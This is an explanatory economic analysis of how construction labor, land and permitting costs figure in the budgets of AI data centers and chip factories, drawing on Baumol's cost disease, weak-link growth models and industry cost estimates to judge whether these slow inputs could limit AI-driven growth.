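# The share of labor, land and approvals in the cost of data centers and chip factories, and what it implies for AI growth

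## What the cost shares are meant to settle

An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers that companies use to train and run AI models. The processors and memory in those servers come from chip factories, or fabs. Building and equipping a large data center or fab costs billions of dollars. Most of this one-time expense, called the capital cost, goes to chips and machinery, and much less goes to construction labor, land and permits.

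A cost share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to one input. The shares of labor, land and approvals (permits, zoning decisions, environmental reviews and agreements to connect to the electricity grid) matter to people who forecast AI growth because AI seems more likely to reduce some of the costs of data centers and chip factories than others. Software already helps engineers design chips, but it is less clear how it would help a crew installing cable or a county board that meets once a month. If AI can improve nearly all the other inputs, the remaining ones may be too small a part of the total to matter, or they may limit how fast the whole project can proceed.

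### The production loop

The production loop is the cycle in which AI services help to make more chips, power and data centers, which then run more AI. It begins with models in existing data centers, which produce code, engineering calculations, plans and instructions for machines. Chip designers use that output to lay out and check new processors that do more computing per dollar or per watt. A chip factory prints the design onto silicon wafers, using tools from specialised suppliers, and other plants package the chips and assemble them into servers. The servers need electricity, which requires new power plants, transmission lines and substations. A new data center brings the servers, power and cooling together to run more AI, some of which is used to make the next chips, chip factories and power plants.

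The stages of this cycle need different amounts of labor, land and permits. Chip design takes engineers and computers but hardly any land. A fab takes a large site, a construction workforce, environmental permits and, later, technicians to run it. A transmission line may cross the land of many owners and need the consent of several authorities. A data center needs a plot within reach of enough power, zoning consent, a grid connection and many electricians and pipefitters. Its owner also pays indirectly for the labor of workers who make transformers, chillers and chipmaking tools, because their wages are part of the price of equipment.

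Robots could one day take over much of the work on site, but factories have to build them first. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Production would still lag behind this ability, since factory workers would have to build each robot from physical components.

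### The Baumol effect

A 1966 study of the finances of the performing arts by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen gave rise to an idea that economists now apply to AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended it to the whole economy. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it. Factories, meanwhile, keep producing more per hour of work. Suppose productivity and wages in factories both rise by 2% a year. The cost of a factory good then stays the same. Musicians' wages must rise at about the same rate, or musicians will eventually leave for other work. Since they play no more concerts per hour, the cost of a concert rises by about 2% a year. This rise in the relative cost of activities whose productivity grows slowly is called the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost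 disease.

*Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) describes an economy that makes only houses and code, with labor as the sole input, and whose people want equal amounts of each. Suppose it has 120 workers, each able to build one house or write one unit of code a year, so 60 work in each trade. Then coders' productivity doubles while builders' stays the same. Coders' pay doubles along with their output, so a unit of code costs the same as before. Builders' pay must also double to keep them building, so a house now costs twice as much as a unit of code. Sixty coders would now write more code than people want, so 20 of them become builders. The economy ends up with 80 houses and 80 units of code, and houses take two thirds of all spending, up from half.

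| Code per coder | Builders | Coders | Output of each good | Houses' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 4 | 96 | 24 | 96 | 80% |
| Without limit | nearly 120 | nearly 0 | nearly 120 | nearly 100% |

The first doubling of the coders' productivity raises output by a third, and the second by only a fifth. Output never passes 120, however productive the coders become, because at that point everybody would be building houses. The builders are still as productive as they were at the start, and people have more of both goods.

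That last fact is the reason for Coey's warning. Statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, and code's share is shrinking, so measured growth can fall to zero even as code becomes enormously abundant. If people can make good use of extra code without extra houses, the growth figures may greatly understate how rich they are. A rising share for the slow sector is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that progress has stopped.

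In a data center, the wage mechanism applies only to site labor, and it assumes that electricians could earn more elsewhere. If AI displaced workers from the fast-growing industries, more people might look for construction jobs, and construction wages would rise less. Land becomes more expensive because the supply of suitable plots in a given place is nearly fixed, and approvals hardly have a market price.

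### Elasticity of substitution

The houses-and-code economy assumes that neither good can replace the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because a workshop needs two wheels per frame whatever the wheels cost. Petrol from two stations on the same road has a very high elasticity, because a small difference in price sends most drivers to the cheaper station.

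When the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes relatively expensive takes a growing share of spending, because buyers cut back proportionally less than its relative price rises. When it is above 1, they cut back by more and the share falls. At exactly 1, the share stays the same. In the example, an elasticity of 1 would have left 60 workers in each trade after the first doubling, producing 60 houses and 120 units of code, with spending still split equally. Baumol also showed that in this case, output of the good with slower productivity growth falls relative to the other, but its share of spending stays constant.

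Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, cite several studies that put the elasticity of substitution between different purchased inputs, and between those inputs and labor, well below 1 and sometimes very close to zero. These estimates describe adjustment over a few years at most. Over that span, a data center probably has little room to substitute one input for another, because its processors can't run without a roof, cooling and a power line.

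The comparison weakens over longer periods. An expensive input gives people a reason to find alternatives, and Coey argues that the elasticity itself changes as they do. An elasticity that holds for three years can therefore be quite wrong for twenty. For example, recordings and broadcasts have become close substitutes for live music. Similarly, the owner of a data center might order more of the plant as factory-built modules, or build where land and permits are easier to get.

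### Which inputs count as slow

A slow input is one whose productivity is assumed to improve little even as AI advances. For data centers and chip factories, the candidates are on-site labor, land and approvals.

Baumol sorted activities into fast and slow ones by asking whether the labor is itself what the customer pays for. In teaching and live music it is, but the buyer of an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it. By that test construction labor belongs with the air conditioner, since the owner of a data center would happily accept the same hall built by half as many electricians. The case for calling construction labor slow is therefore weaker than the case for live music, because it has to rest on a forecast about robots and building methods that could turn out wrong.

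The supply of land can barely grow, though better chips get more computing out of each acre. How long approvals take depends on laws, officials and objectors. AI could speed up the paperwork, but shortening a statutory notice period would take a change in the law, which a legislature could make in a single session.

Baumol called his division "a matter of degree rather than an absolute dichotomy", and the list of slow inputs deserves the same caution, because it is an assumption and much depends on it. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an episode of the research organisation Forethought's podcast, presents an estimate that instead treats labor as free. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The estimate uses input-output tables, which are national accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast an economy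 could copy itself. On this estimate, the economy could double roughly once a year, even with heavy regulation. Growth should be slower if human labor stays in the calculation as a slow input.

### Two readings of a small share

Suppose that on-site labor makes up 5% of a facility's capital cost (an invented figure). If wages on the site rise by 10%, the project costs 0.5% more, and if they double, it costs 5% more. No owner would cancel a profitable data center over that, so on this reading slow inputs barely constrain the production loop.

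Hulten's theorem, a well-known result named after the economist Charles Hulten, supports this way of reasoning. It holds for small changes in a competitive economy. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains it with oil: when oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% multiplied by the ratio of oil sales to total output. A similar limit applies to productivity gains. According to the blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), fully automating an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, such as software, would add only about 2% to GDP, unless it also made other industries more productive.

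The other reading is that a small input can be essential, in which case its cost share understates the harm from a shortage. Baqaee and Farhi note that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, but losing most of the electricity supply would presumably do more damage than losing most of Walmart. During the oil shocks of the 1970s, oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so by the end of the decade a further shock of the same size did nearly four times the harm. Allowing for this rise in oil's share increases Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage to world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

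A more drastic case is a blackout that hit all of Chile. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) used transaction data to estimate that economic activity fell by 35% that day and that half of the loss was recovered in the following days. The fall was far larger than electricity's share of an ordinary budget would suggest. It is an imperfect guide to the production loop, because Chilean firms lost their power all at once and had no time to adapt, whereas the supply of electricians or building plots grows, but slowly. The recovery suggests that part of the damage was delay, and a late permit likewise delays a data center more often than it prevents one.

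Economists who study AI and growth have built the second reading into their models. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people have almost nothing left to do. Labor still earns around two thirds of GDP, because the last human tasks are indispensable and expensive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. In the simplest version of their model, if every task except one is in unlimited supply, total output equals the output of that one task.

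In their simulations of the US economy, growth depends heavily on how fast the weak links disappear. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

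These two readings are compatible because the first describes a small change from today's prices, while the second describes what happens after many rounds of the feedback loop, when chips and machines have become cheap but the slow inputs have not. Even then, a small share for the slow inputs allows a lot of growth. Windows on Theory gives the example of a worker who automates 90% of the working day and can then do at most ten times as much.

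Deciding which reading fits data centers and fabs, and over what period, first requires correct cost shares. Electricians' wages are a larger share of the cost of the building alone than of the building and its chips together, and neither figure includes the labor used to make purchased equipment. A rule must then convert the shares into limits on cost and output, taking into account the elasticity of substitution and how much the other inputs improve. Economists also disagree about whether the loop could grow separately from the rest of the economy.

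The result still needs a check against physical quantities and time, such as how many electricians a region has, how much power its grid can deliver, and how many months a review takes. Budgets record these poorly. For example, a $50,000 permit fee is the same share of the cost whether the permit arrives in two weeks or two years.

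## Breaking down the cost of a data center

US spending on data center buildings has reached an annual rate of $85 billion, 73% more than a year earlier (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). This Census Bureau figure excludes the servers and racks inside. Applying labor's share of this spending to the full cost of a working data center would therefore overstate wages by a factor of about three.

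Anyone breaking down the cost of a data center has to choose a unit of power and decide which expenses to include before assigning an amount to each.

### Choosing the unit of power

A data center's size is usually measured by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the demand of a million US homes. The figure depends on which equipment it covers. Epoch AI distinguishes the power drawn by the AI chips, by the servers that hold them, by all the IT equipment (which adds the switches between servers), and by the whole site (which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses). Here, "server power" means the power drawn by all the IT equipment.

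Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its servers use. Construction costs depend on the peak PUE rather than the yearly average, because the owner must buy enough chillers and transformers for the hottest afternoon of the year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners.

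The choice of unit changes the dollar figures but not the shares, as long as every cost uses the same unit. Suppose a contractor quotes $10 billion for the facility per gigawatt of whole-site power, and a dealer quotes $26 billion for IT equipment per gigawatt of server power. If the site needs 1.3 gigawatts for each gigawatt of server power, the facility costs $13 billion per gigawatt of server power, or 33% of the total. Adding the two quotes without converting them would put its share at 28%.

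The cost of a data center per gigawatt depends on which equipment's power is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's current method gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, split into $26 billion and $12 billion. The 14% drop probably reflects a change of unit rather than cheaper data centers, as the older figure most likely counted only the servers' power. Epoch AI assumes that all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much power as the AI servers alone, and dividing the 2025 figures by 1.14 gives $39 billion, $26 billion and $12 billion. Both versions also come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. In both, everything other than IT equipment makes up 32% of the total.

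### Deciding what belongs in the total

The IT equipment makes the biggest difference. Real estate developers usually leave it out because their tenants buy it, whereas a technology company that builds for itself pays for everything. Even when the total includes the equipment, the facility's share depends on which chips the owner chooses. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center in China would cost $2.4 billion to construct with either Huawei's or Nvidia's chips. Huawei's AI servers would add about $4.2 billion, and servers with Nvidia's H200 chips about $13.8 billion. Construction would therefore be 37% of the total with Huawei's servers and 15% with Nvidia's.

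Most budgets usually exclude power plants, on the assumption that the site buys its electricity from the grid. Grid works are harder to classify. Epoch AI counts the substation that serves the site, but a utility may build a new transmission line itself and recover the money through its electricity rates, which turns a capital cost into a yearly one.

The upfront cost also includes interest paid during construction. If the facility takes two years to build and the owner borrows at 8% a year, spending the $12 billion evenly over that time, the average dollar is outstanding for one year and interest adds about $1 billion. The servers add little interest if they arrive near the end of construction. Interest paid after opening belongs only in the yearly cost.

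The table applies these choices to Epoch AI's current figures, per gigawatt of server power. The last column is for a hypothetical item that always costs $1 billion. The power plant's $8 billion cost is a rough figure, derived below from estimates of on-site generation.

| What the total includes | Total | Facility's share | Share of a $1 billion item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility only | $12 billion | 100% | 8.3% |
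| Facility and IT equipment | $38 billion | 32% | 2.6% |
| Facility, IT equipment and interest during construction | $39 billion | 33% | 2.6% |
| Facility, IT equipment and on-site power plant | $46 billion | 43% | 2.2% |

Including the IT equipment cuts the item's share of the cost by more than two thirds. The other choices hardly change that share, although including a power plant makes the facility as a whole much more important.

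### Comparing the main estimates

Several estimates are for data centers filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), by the investment research firm Bernstein, puts the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt. That is $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million pays for computing hardware and $2.5 million (42%) for the facility. AI chips alone make up 39% of the total, and much of that is Nvidia's profit. Bernstein's later estimates are per gigawatt of power for the whole site, which is taken to be 1.15 times the power for the servers (a PUE of 1.15). If the 2025 estimate uses the same basis, it comes to about $40 billion per gigawatt of server power, close to Epoch AI's figure. Nvidia's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought referred to future, more expensive chips.

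Three economists at the Bank of Italy divide the cost of the same kind of rack into more lines. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, averaged several industry sources and adjusted older figures for liquid cooling. They arrive at $4.5 million per rack:

| Item | Cost per rack | Share of total | Share without the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million | 67% | – |
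| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% | 35% |
| Cooling | $0.38 million | 8% | 25% |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% | 16% |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% | 8% |
| Other | $0.24 million | 5% | 16% |

If each rack draws 145 kilowatts, as ChinaTalk assumes, and racks account for 90% of server power, as Bernstein assumes, this works out to about $28 billion per gigawatt of server power. This is the lowest of the estimates, partly because its rack and facility costs are both below Bernstein's. The economists acknowledge that their table may omit some separate networking and storage hardware. Adding it would raise the total and push the IT share above 67%, so the close match with Epoch AI's 68% is partly luck.

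Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion. About two thirds of that is for IT equipment, and the rest is for real estate and power infrastructure.

Building the facility alone, without AI chips, costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt on an empty site in the US or Canada, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide, as summarised in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Power infrastructure accounts for 21% of that budget, the building shell and sitework 17%, contingencies 16% and land 7%. Silicon Valley, Chicago and New York are among the most expensive places to build, and Texas is among the cheapest.

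If those megawatts measure server power, Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt is towards the low end of the range. With IT equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt, the facility makes up 26% to 47% of the total cost across that range. A third is a reasonable central figure, but an expensive site could push the share much higher. Cushman & Wakefield's average facility cost per megawatt also rose 21% from late 2024, while general inflation was about 5%. IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026) lists the firm's explanations, including supply shortages, higher wages for skilled workers and more expensive components.

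Land is 7% of Cushman & Wakefield's budget, which covers only the facility. The facility is 32% of the full capital cost in Epoch AI's budget, so land is about 2% of the full cost (0.07 × 0.32 = 0.022). Carpinelli and colleagues' table gives a similar result, with land at 8% of the cost without the rack and 3% with it. Cushman & Wakefield is also one of their sources, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between independent estimates.

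### Newer chips and memory prices

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports that Morgan Stanley estimates the cost of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack that follows the GB200 generation, at $7.8 million. A GB300 rack, a late version of the previous generation, costs about $4 million. Memory makes up about a quarter of the new rack's cost.

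Bernstein's 2026 estimates show how much the cost of a data center depends on the memory and storage inside it. In June the firm put a Rubin rack at $9.1 million and a full data center at $47 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. By October it had lowered the rack to $7.5 million and the data center to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), an article on another Chinese site.

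About a quarter of the cut to the rack's price came from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each AI chip. Bernstein lowered its assumed price from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte, which saves about $0.4 million per rack. Roughly two thirds came from storage, whose cost fell from $1.28 million to $0.22 million. Bernstein now expects each rack to contain less storage and leaves external storage out of the rack's cost, so part of the apparent saving only reflects a change in what the estimate counts. Because the firm also lowered its facility estimate from $15 billion to $12.7 billion, the facility's share was 32% in both months.

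A more expensive rack also uses more power, so the cost per gigawatt rises by a smaller percentage than the cost of the rack. In Bernstein's October figures, a Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack, but a gigawatt of Rubin capacity costs only 8% more. A system of Google's TPU chips costs less than 40% as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws about 80 kilowatts rather than 220, so a gigawatt data center needs many more of them and costs nearly the same. Per gigawatt, Rubin is the most expensive design in the comparison and OpenAI's own chip is the cheapest, at $34.6 billion. The facility accounts for $12.7 billion in both cases, which is 32% of the total for Rubin and 37% for OpenAI's chip.

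At least one recent estimate is higher. ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports a Bank of America estimate of $49 million to $57 million per megawatt, or $49 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Stated cost | Per gigawatt of server power | Facility's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $44 billion per gigawatt | about $39 billion | 32% |
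| Bernstein, 2025 (GB200) | $35 billion per gigawatt | about $40 billion | 42% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues (GB200) | $4.5 million per rack | about $28 billion | 33% |
| Bernstein, June 2026 (Rubin) | $47 billion per gigawatt | about $54 billion | 32% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion per gigawatt | $41–47 billion, depending on the unit | about 33% |
| Bernstein, October 2026 (Rubin) | $39.5 billion per gigawatt | about $45 billion | 32% |
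| Epoch AI, current | $38 billion per gigawatt | $38 billion | 32% |

The estimates of total cost differ by almost a factor of two, but most put the facility's share at about a third, so the shares are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

None of these figures measures the cost of computing. According to Bernstein, a Rubin rack performs 3.5 times as many operations per second as its predecessor. It also uses more power, but a gigawatt of Rubin racks still does more than twice as much computing as a gigawatt of the older racks. The same land, building and wages therefore support more than twice the computing, although their share of the budget has barely changed. A forecast of AI growth based only on cost shares would miss this improvement.

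### Power infrastructure

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, switchgear (banks of switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply and disconnects faulty circuits, and smaller transformers lower the voltage again for the server halls. If the supply fails, batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start. In Bernstein's 2025 estimate, generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total cost, transformers 5% and battery systems 4%. At $35 billion per gigawatt, those shares come to $2.1 billion, $1.8 billion and $1.4 billion.

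This equipment has become more expensive and slower to arrive. According to Cushman & Wakefield's guide, prices rose by 60% for switchgear, 33% for generators and motors, and 29% for transformers between December 2021 and early 2026. Buyers now wait 60 to 100 weeks for a generator and 68 to 113 weeks for some transformers.

Estimates of the electrical share vary more than estimates for the whole facility. Cushman & Wakefield's 21% for power infrastructure would be $2.5 billion of Epoch AI's $12 billion facility. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply 35%, or $4.2 billion. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* (2025) gives 35–40% for power equipment alone and lists construction labor, engineering and design separately. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The four lines that CRE Daily lists from Cushman & Wakefield's budget add up to only 61%, so the remaining 39% may include some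 electrical equipment. The budget also has a separate line for contingencies, some of which may pay for electrical work.

Part of the cost of power can also appear in the price of land. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes a widening gap in value between sites with and without a power supply. A developer who pays extra for a plot with a grid connection is buying access to electricity, but the budget lists the expense under land.

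Weak grids also raise construction costs. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, modelled facility costs in more than 4,000 regions worldwide. In North America, grid limits add as much as $1.13 billion per gigawatt of server power compared with the world average. Extra backup for power cuts caused by bad weather adds another $0.4 billion.

A site that generates its own power costs much more to build. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, facilities cost a world average of $17.7 billion per gigawatt of server power if data centers facing grid delays build their own generation. If companies instead place the new capacity wherever in the world conditions are best, the average falls to $9.6 billion. The $8.1 billion difference is only a rough estimate of the cost of a power plant. Cheaper land at the better sites inflates it, while on-site generation at some of those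 sites reduces it. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for a site on the grid from the $17.7 billion gives $5.7 billion instead.

On-site generation therefore adds roughly $6 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt and raises the facility's share of the capital cost from 32% to between 41% and 43%. The owner saves on grid electricity, but perhaps not enough to cover the cost of the plant. Under the price and usage assumptions in Epoch AI's model of yearly costs, a gigawatt of servers on the grid would use about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. At the 13% yearly charge the model applies to facilities, an $8 billion power plant would cost about $1 billion a year before fuel. Some owners build one anyway because it lets them open sooner than a grid connection would.

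### From upfront cost to yearly cost

Servers wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. A share of the upfront cost therefore overstates how much the facility adds to the cost of running AI year after year. Economists correct for this with a capital recovery factor, which turns a purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover both the price and the return investors expect. If *r* is the yearly rate of return and *N* the asset's life in years, the factor is

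*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*)

At a rate of 10%, for example, an asset that lasts five years costs 26% of its price each year, and one that lasts 15 years costs 13%.

Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities. The conversion then takes three steps:

- IT equipment: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.24 billion a year
- Facility: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.56 billion a year
- Facility's share: $1.56 billion ÷ $7.80 billion = 20%

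The facility accounts for 32% of the upfront cost but 20% of the yearly capital cost. Epoch AI's older split, $14 billion for the facility and $30 billion for the rest, gives the same result.

The yearly cost of a data center depends heavily on how long its servers last. In Epoch AI's model, the full yearly cost, including electricity, maintenance and taxes, is $8.5 billion per gigawatt. It rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. At a 10% rate of return, with the facility's charge unchanged, the facility's share of the yearly capital cost would be about 13% with three-year servers and 23% with seven-year servers. Bernstein's simpler calculation divides the whole $39.5 billion by six years, which leaves the facility's share at 32% because it treats the building as if it lasted no longer than the chips.

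Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost is only the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At a 10% return, land worth $0.84 billion costs $84 million a year, or about 1% of the yearly capital cost.

The staff who run a data center are not part of its capital cost, but they are also a small expense. Bernstein thinks even the largest sites need only 8 to 10 people. ChinaTalk assumes 500 for a 400-megawatt Microsoft site in Wisconsin, at a cost of about $60 million a year. At that rate, staff for a one-gigawatt site would cost only about 2% as much as the yearly capital charges.

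The upfront share describes the cost of expanding quickly, because a company that adds a gigawatt of new capacity has to pay for a whole facility at once. The yearly share is a better guide to the long-run cost of AI services, since an owner can replace the servers several times without buying a new site or building.

### A reference budget

The budget below is for a grid-powered US data center in 2026, per gigawatt of server power. It uses Epoch AI's current totals because it is clear what unit they use and which costs they include. It leaves out power plants, interest during construction and running costs.

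| Item | Cost | Share of facility | Share of capital cost | Share of yearly capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $26.0 billion | – | 68% | 80% |
| Electrical systems | $4.2 billion | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| Cooling | $2.2 billion | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| Building and sitework | $2.0 billion | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Land | $0.8 billion | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Fees, contingency and other | $2.8 billion | 23% | 7% | 5% |
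| Total | $38.0 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The breakdown of the facility's cost is less certain than the total. The electrical share is based on Carpinelli and colleagues, and the shares for land and the building are based on Cushman & Wakefield. The cooling share is a compromise between Carpinelli and colleagues' 25%, McKinsey's 12–18% and the 14% in Bernstein's October estimate. The remaining 23% is close to the sum of Cushman & Wakefield's 16% for contingencies and McKinsey's 5–10% for professional services. It also has to cover permit fees.

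Using Bernstein's October figures for Rubin would make the total about 1.2 times as large and leave the facility's share at 32%. A site with its own power plant would cost $6 billion to $8 billion more. Wages are not listed separately because the amounts for electrical systems, cooling and the building already include installation labor.

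## Finding the construction labor in a data-center budget

A data-center developer usually hires contractors for the electrical work, the cooling and the building, and each contractor quotes a price that combines wages with materials, overhead and profit. Published budgets usually list these contract prices, so they don't show construction labor separately. The labor line in Epoch AI's model of yearly costs covers the staff who run the site, not the workers who built it.

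In the reference budget, electrical systems, cooling, the building and sitework cost $8.4 billion per gigawatt of server power, or 22% of the capital cost. Most of this pays for things like switchgear, chillers and steel rather than labor. We can estimate the wages by counting the workers and multiplying by what each one costs, or by looking up how much of their revenue contractors spend on payroll.

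### Counting workers and hours

Construction labor cost is roughly the number of workers on site times the years they work times the full annual cost of a worker. In round numbers, 5,000 workers for two years is 10,000 worker-years, which cost $1.5 billion at $150,000 each. That is 3.4% of the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, or 3.9% of its current estimate of $38 billion.

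Crews at the largest sites are about this size or larger. Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI and its partners, needed over 9,000 workers at the peak of work on its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, according to Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) predicted a peak of 5,000 workers at Hyperion, the company's campus in Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts the peak for an enlarged campus at 7,500. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that the developer DataBank expected to need 4,000 to 5,000 workers at its campus in Red Oak, Texas, whereas peak crews on data center projects once reached only 750.

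Multiplying the peak number of workers by the length of the project overstates the work, because crews grow and shrink. Abilene had just over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025, about half a year after work began (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Job counts in announcements are even harder to use, because we can't convert them to worker-years without knowing how long each job lasts. OpenAI once estimated 14,000 construction jobs for a five-gigawatt campus, or 2,800 per gigawatt. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) gives around 700 union tradespeople for a whole campus in Michigan.

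Hours are a better basis. Some 8,000 people have worked 20 million hours at the first Abilene campus, according to a statement by Oracle, one of OpenAI's partners, in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow 2026). At 2,000 hours a year, that is 10,000 worker-years. The first two phases have a capacity of 830 megawatts, according to *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*, by the trade journalist Larry Bernstein (2026). If that figure refers to server power, and all the hours went into those two phases, the campus has taken about 24,000 hours per megawatt, or 12,000 worker-years per gigawatt.

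The final figure could be higher because the campus was far from finished. Epoch AI put its operating capacity at about 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026. The final figure could also be lower if some of the hours went into a third phase. Oracle's headcount is also hard to reconcile with a peak of over 9,000, so its figures may be imprecise.

Other estimates are lower. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that installing the electrical and mechanical systems of a conventional AI data hall takes about 12,000 hours per megawatt, or 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt, excluding the groundworks and the shell. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by a Washington think tank, assumes 5,000 worker-years per gigawatt for the whole job. The consultancy Chmura cites 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt at peak, with each building taking 18 to 36 months. That implies at most 6,000 worker-years per gigawatt.

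Abilene's hours deserve the most weight because they come from a real gigawatt-scale project rather than a model. But Abilene is a single project, and its owner was in a great hurry. Crowded sites and tired crews may well need more hours for the same work.

### What a year of work costs

Construction workers on the hiring platform Skillit earn an average of $39.33 an hour on data centers and $29.80 on other projects, according to Fortune (2025). Employers pay considerably more than these wages for each hour of work.

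One reason is overtime. An electrician at Abilene described 60-hour weeks to Chow, and a union electrician in Virginia said such weeks are now common on data center jobs. If hours beyond 40 earn time and a half, a 60-hour week costs 70 hours' pay, which raises the average hourly rate by a sixth. Insurance, retirement benefits and legally required charges add another 28% to construction pay, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Many workers come from far away, and Tolomia lists daily allowances and relocation among the rising costs. The table includes an assumed allowance of $100 for a ten-hour day.

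| Component | Cost per hour worked |
|---|---|
| Base pay | $39.33 |
| Overtime in a 60-hour week | $6.56 |
| Benefits and legally required charges | $12.94 |
| Travel allowance (assumed) | $10.00 |
| Total | $68.83 |

On these figures, 2,000 hours of work cost about $138,000. Base pay accounts for only $79,000 of that, so an estimate that leaves out overtime, benefits and travel omits more than 40% of the cost. Electricians cost more than the average worker. Bontigui and colleagues put their pay at roughly $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums, which comes to about $162,000 for 2,000 hours once benefits are added. The round figure of $150,000 is therefore about right.

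Abilene's 12,000 worker-years per gigawatt cost about $1.7 billion at $138,000 each. That is 4.4% of the total capital cost in the reference budget and 14% of the facility portion. Using CSIS's figure of 5,000 worker-years, the cost is $0.7 billion, or 1.8% of the total.

### Starting from contractors' payrolls

The other method needs the share of contractors' revenue that goes to payroll. Mewayz's *NAICS 23821*, a page of industry statistics, reports that US electrical contractors had a payroll of $68.4 billion and receipts of $247.6 billion, which makes the share 27.6%. The page is undated, but its count of firms matches the Census count for 2022 in IEC's *Economic Impact of Merit Shop Electrical Contractors* (2026), a study for a trade association. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2002 Economic Census puts the share at 30% for plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors.

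Labor's share of the building line is harder to estimate. General contractors spend only about an eighth of their revenue on payroll because they pass most of the work to specialists such as concrete and steel crews. The specialists' own payroll share is a better guide. It was 29% in Hawaii in 2022, according to the State of Hawaii's *Characteristics of the Construction Industry (NAICS 23)*. Hawaii is a small and unusual market, but its figure is close to the national one for electrical contractors.

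Payroll in the census excludes what employers pay for fringe benefits, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, so the last column adds the same 28% as before. (In Hawaii, benefits came to a third of payroll.)

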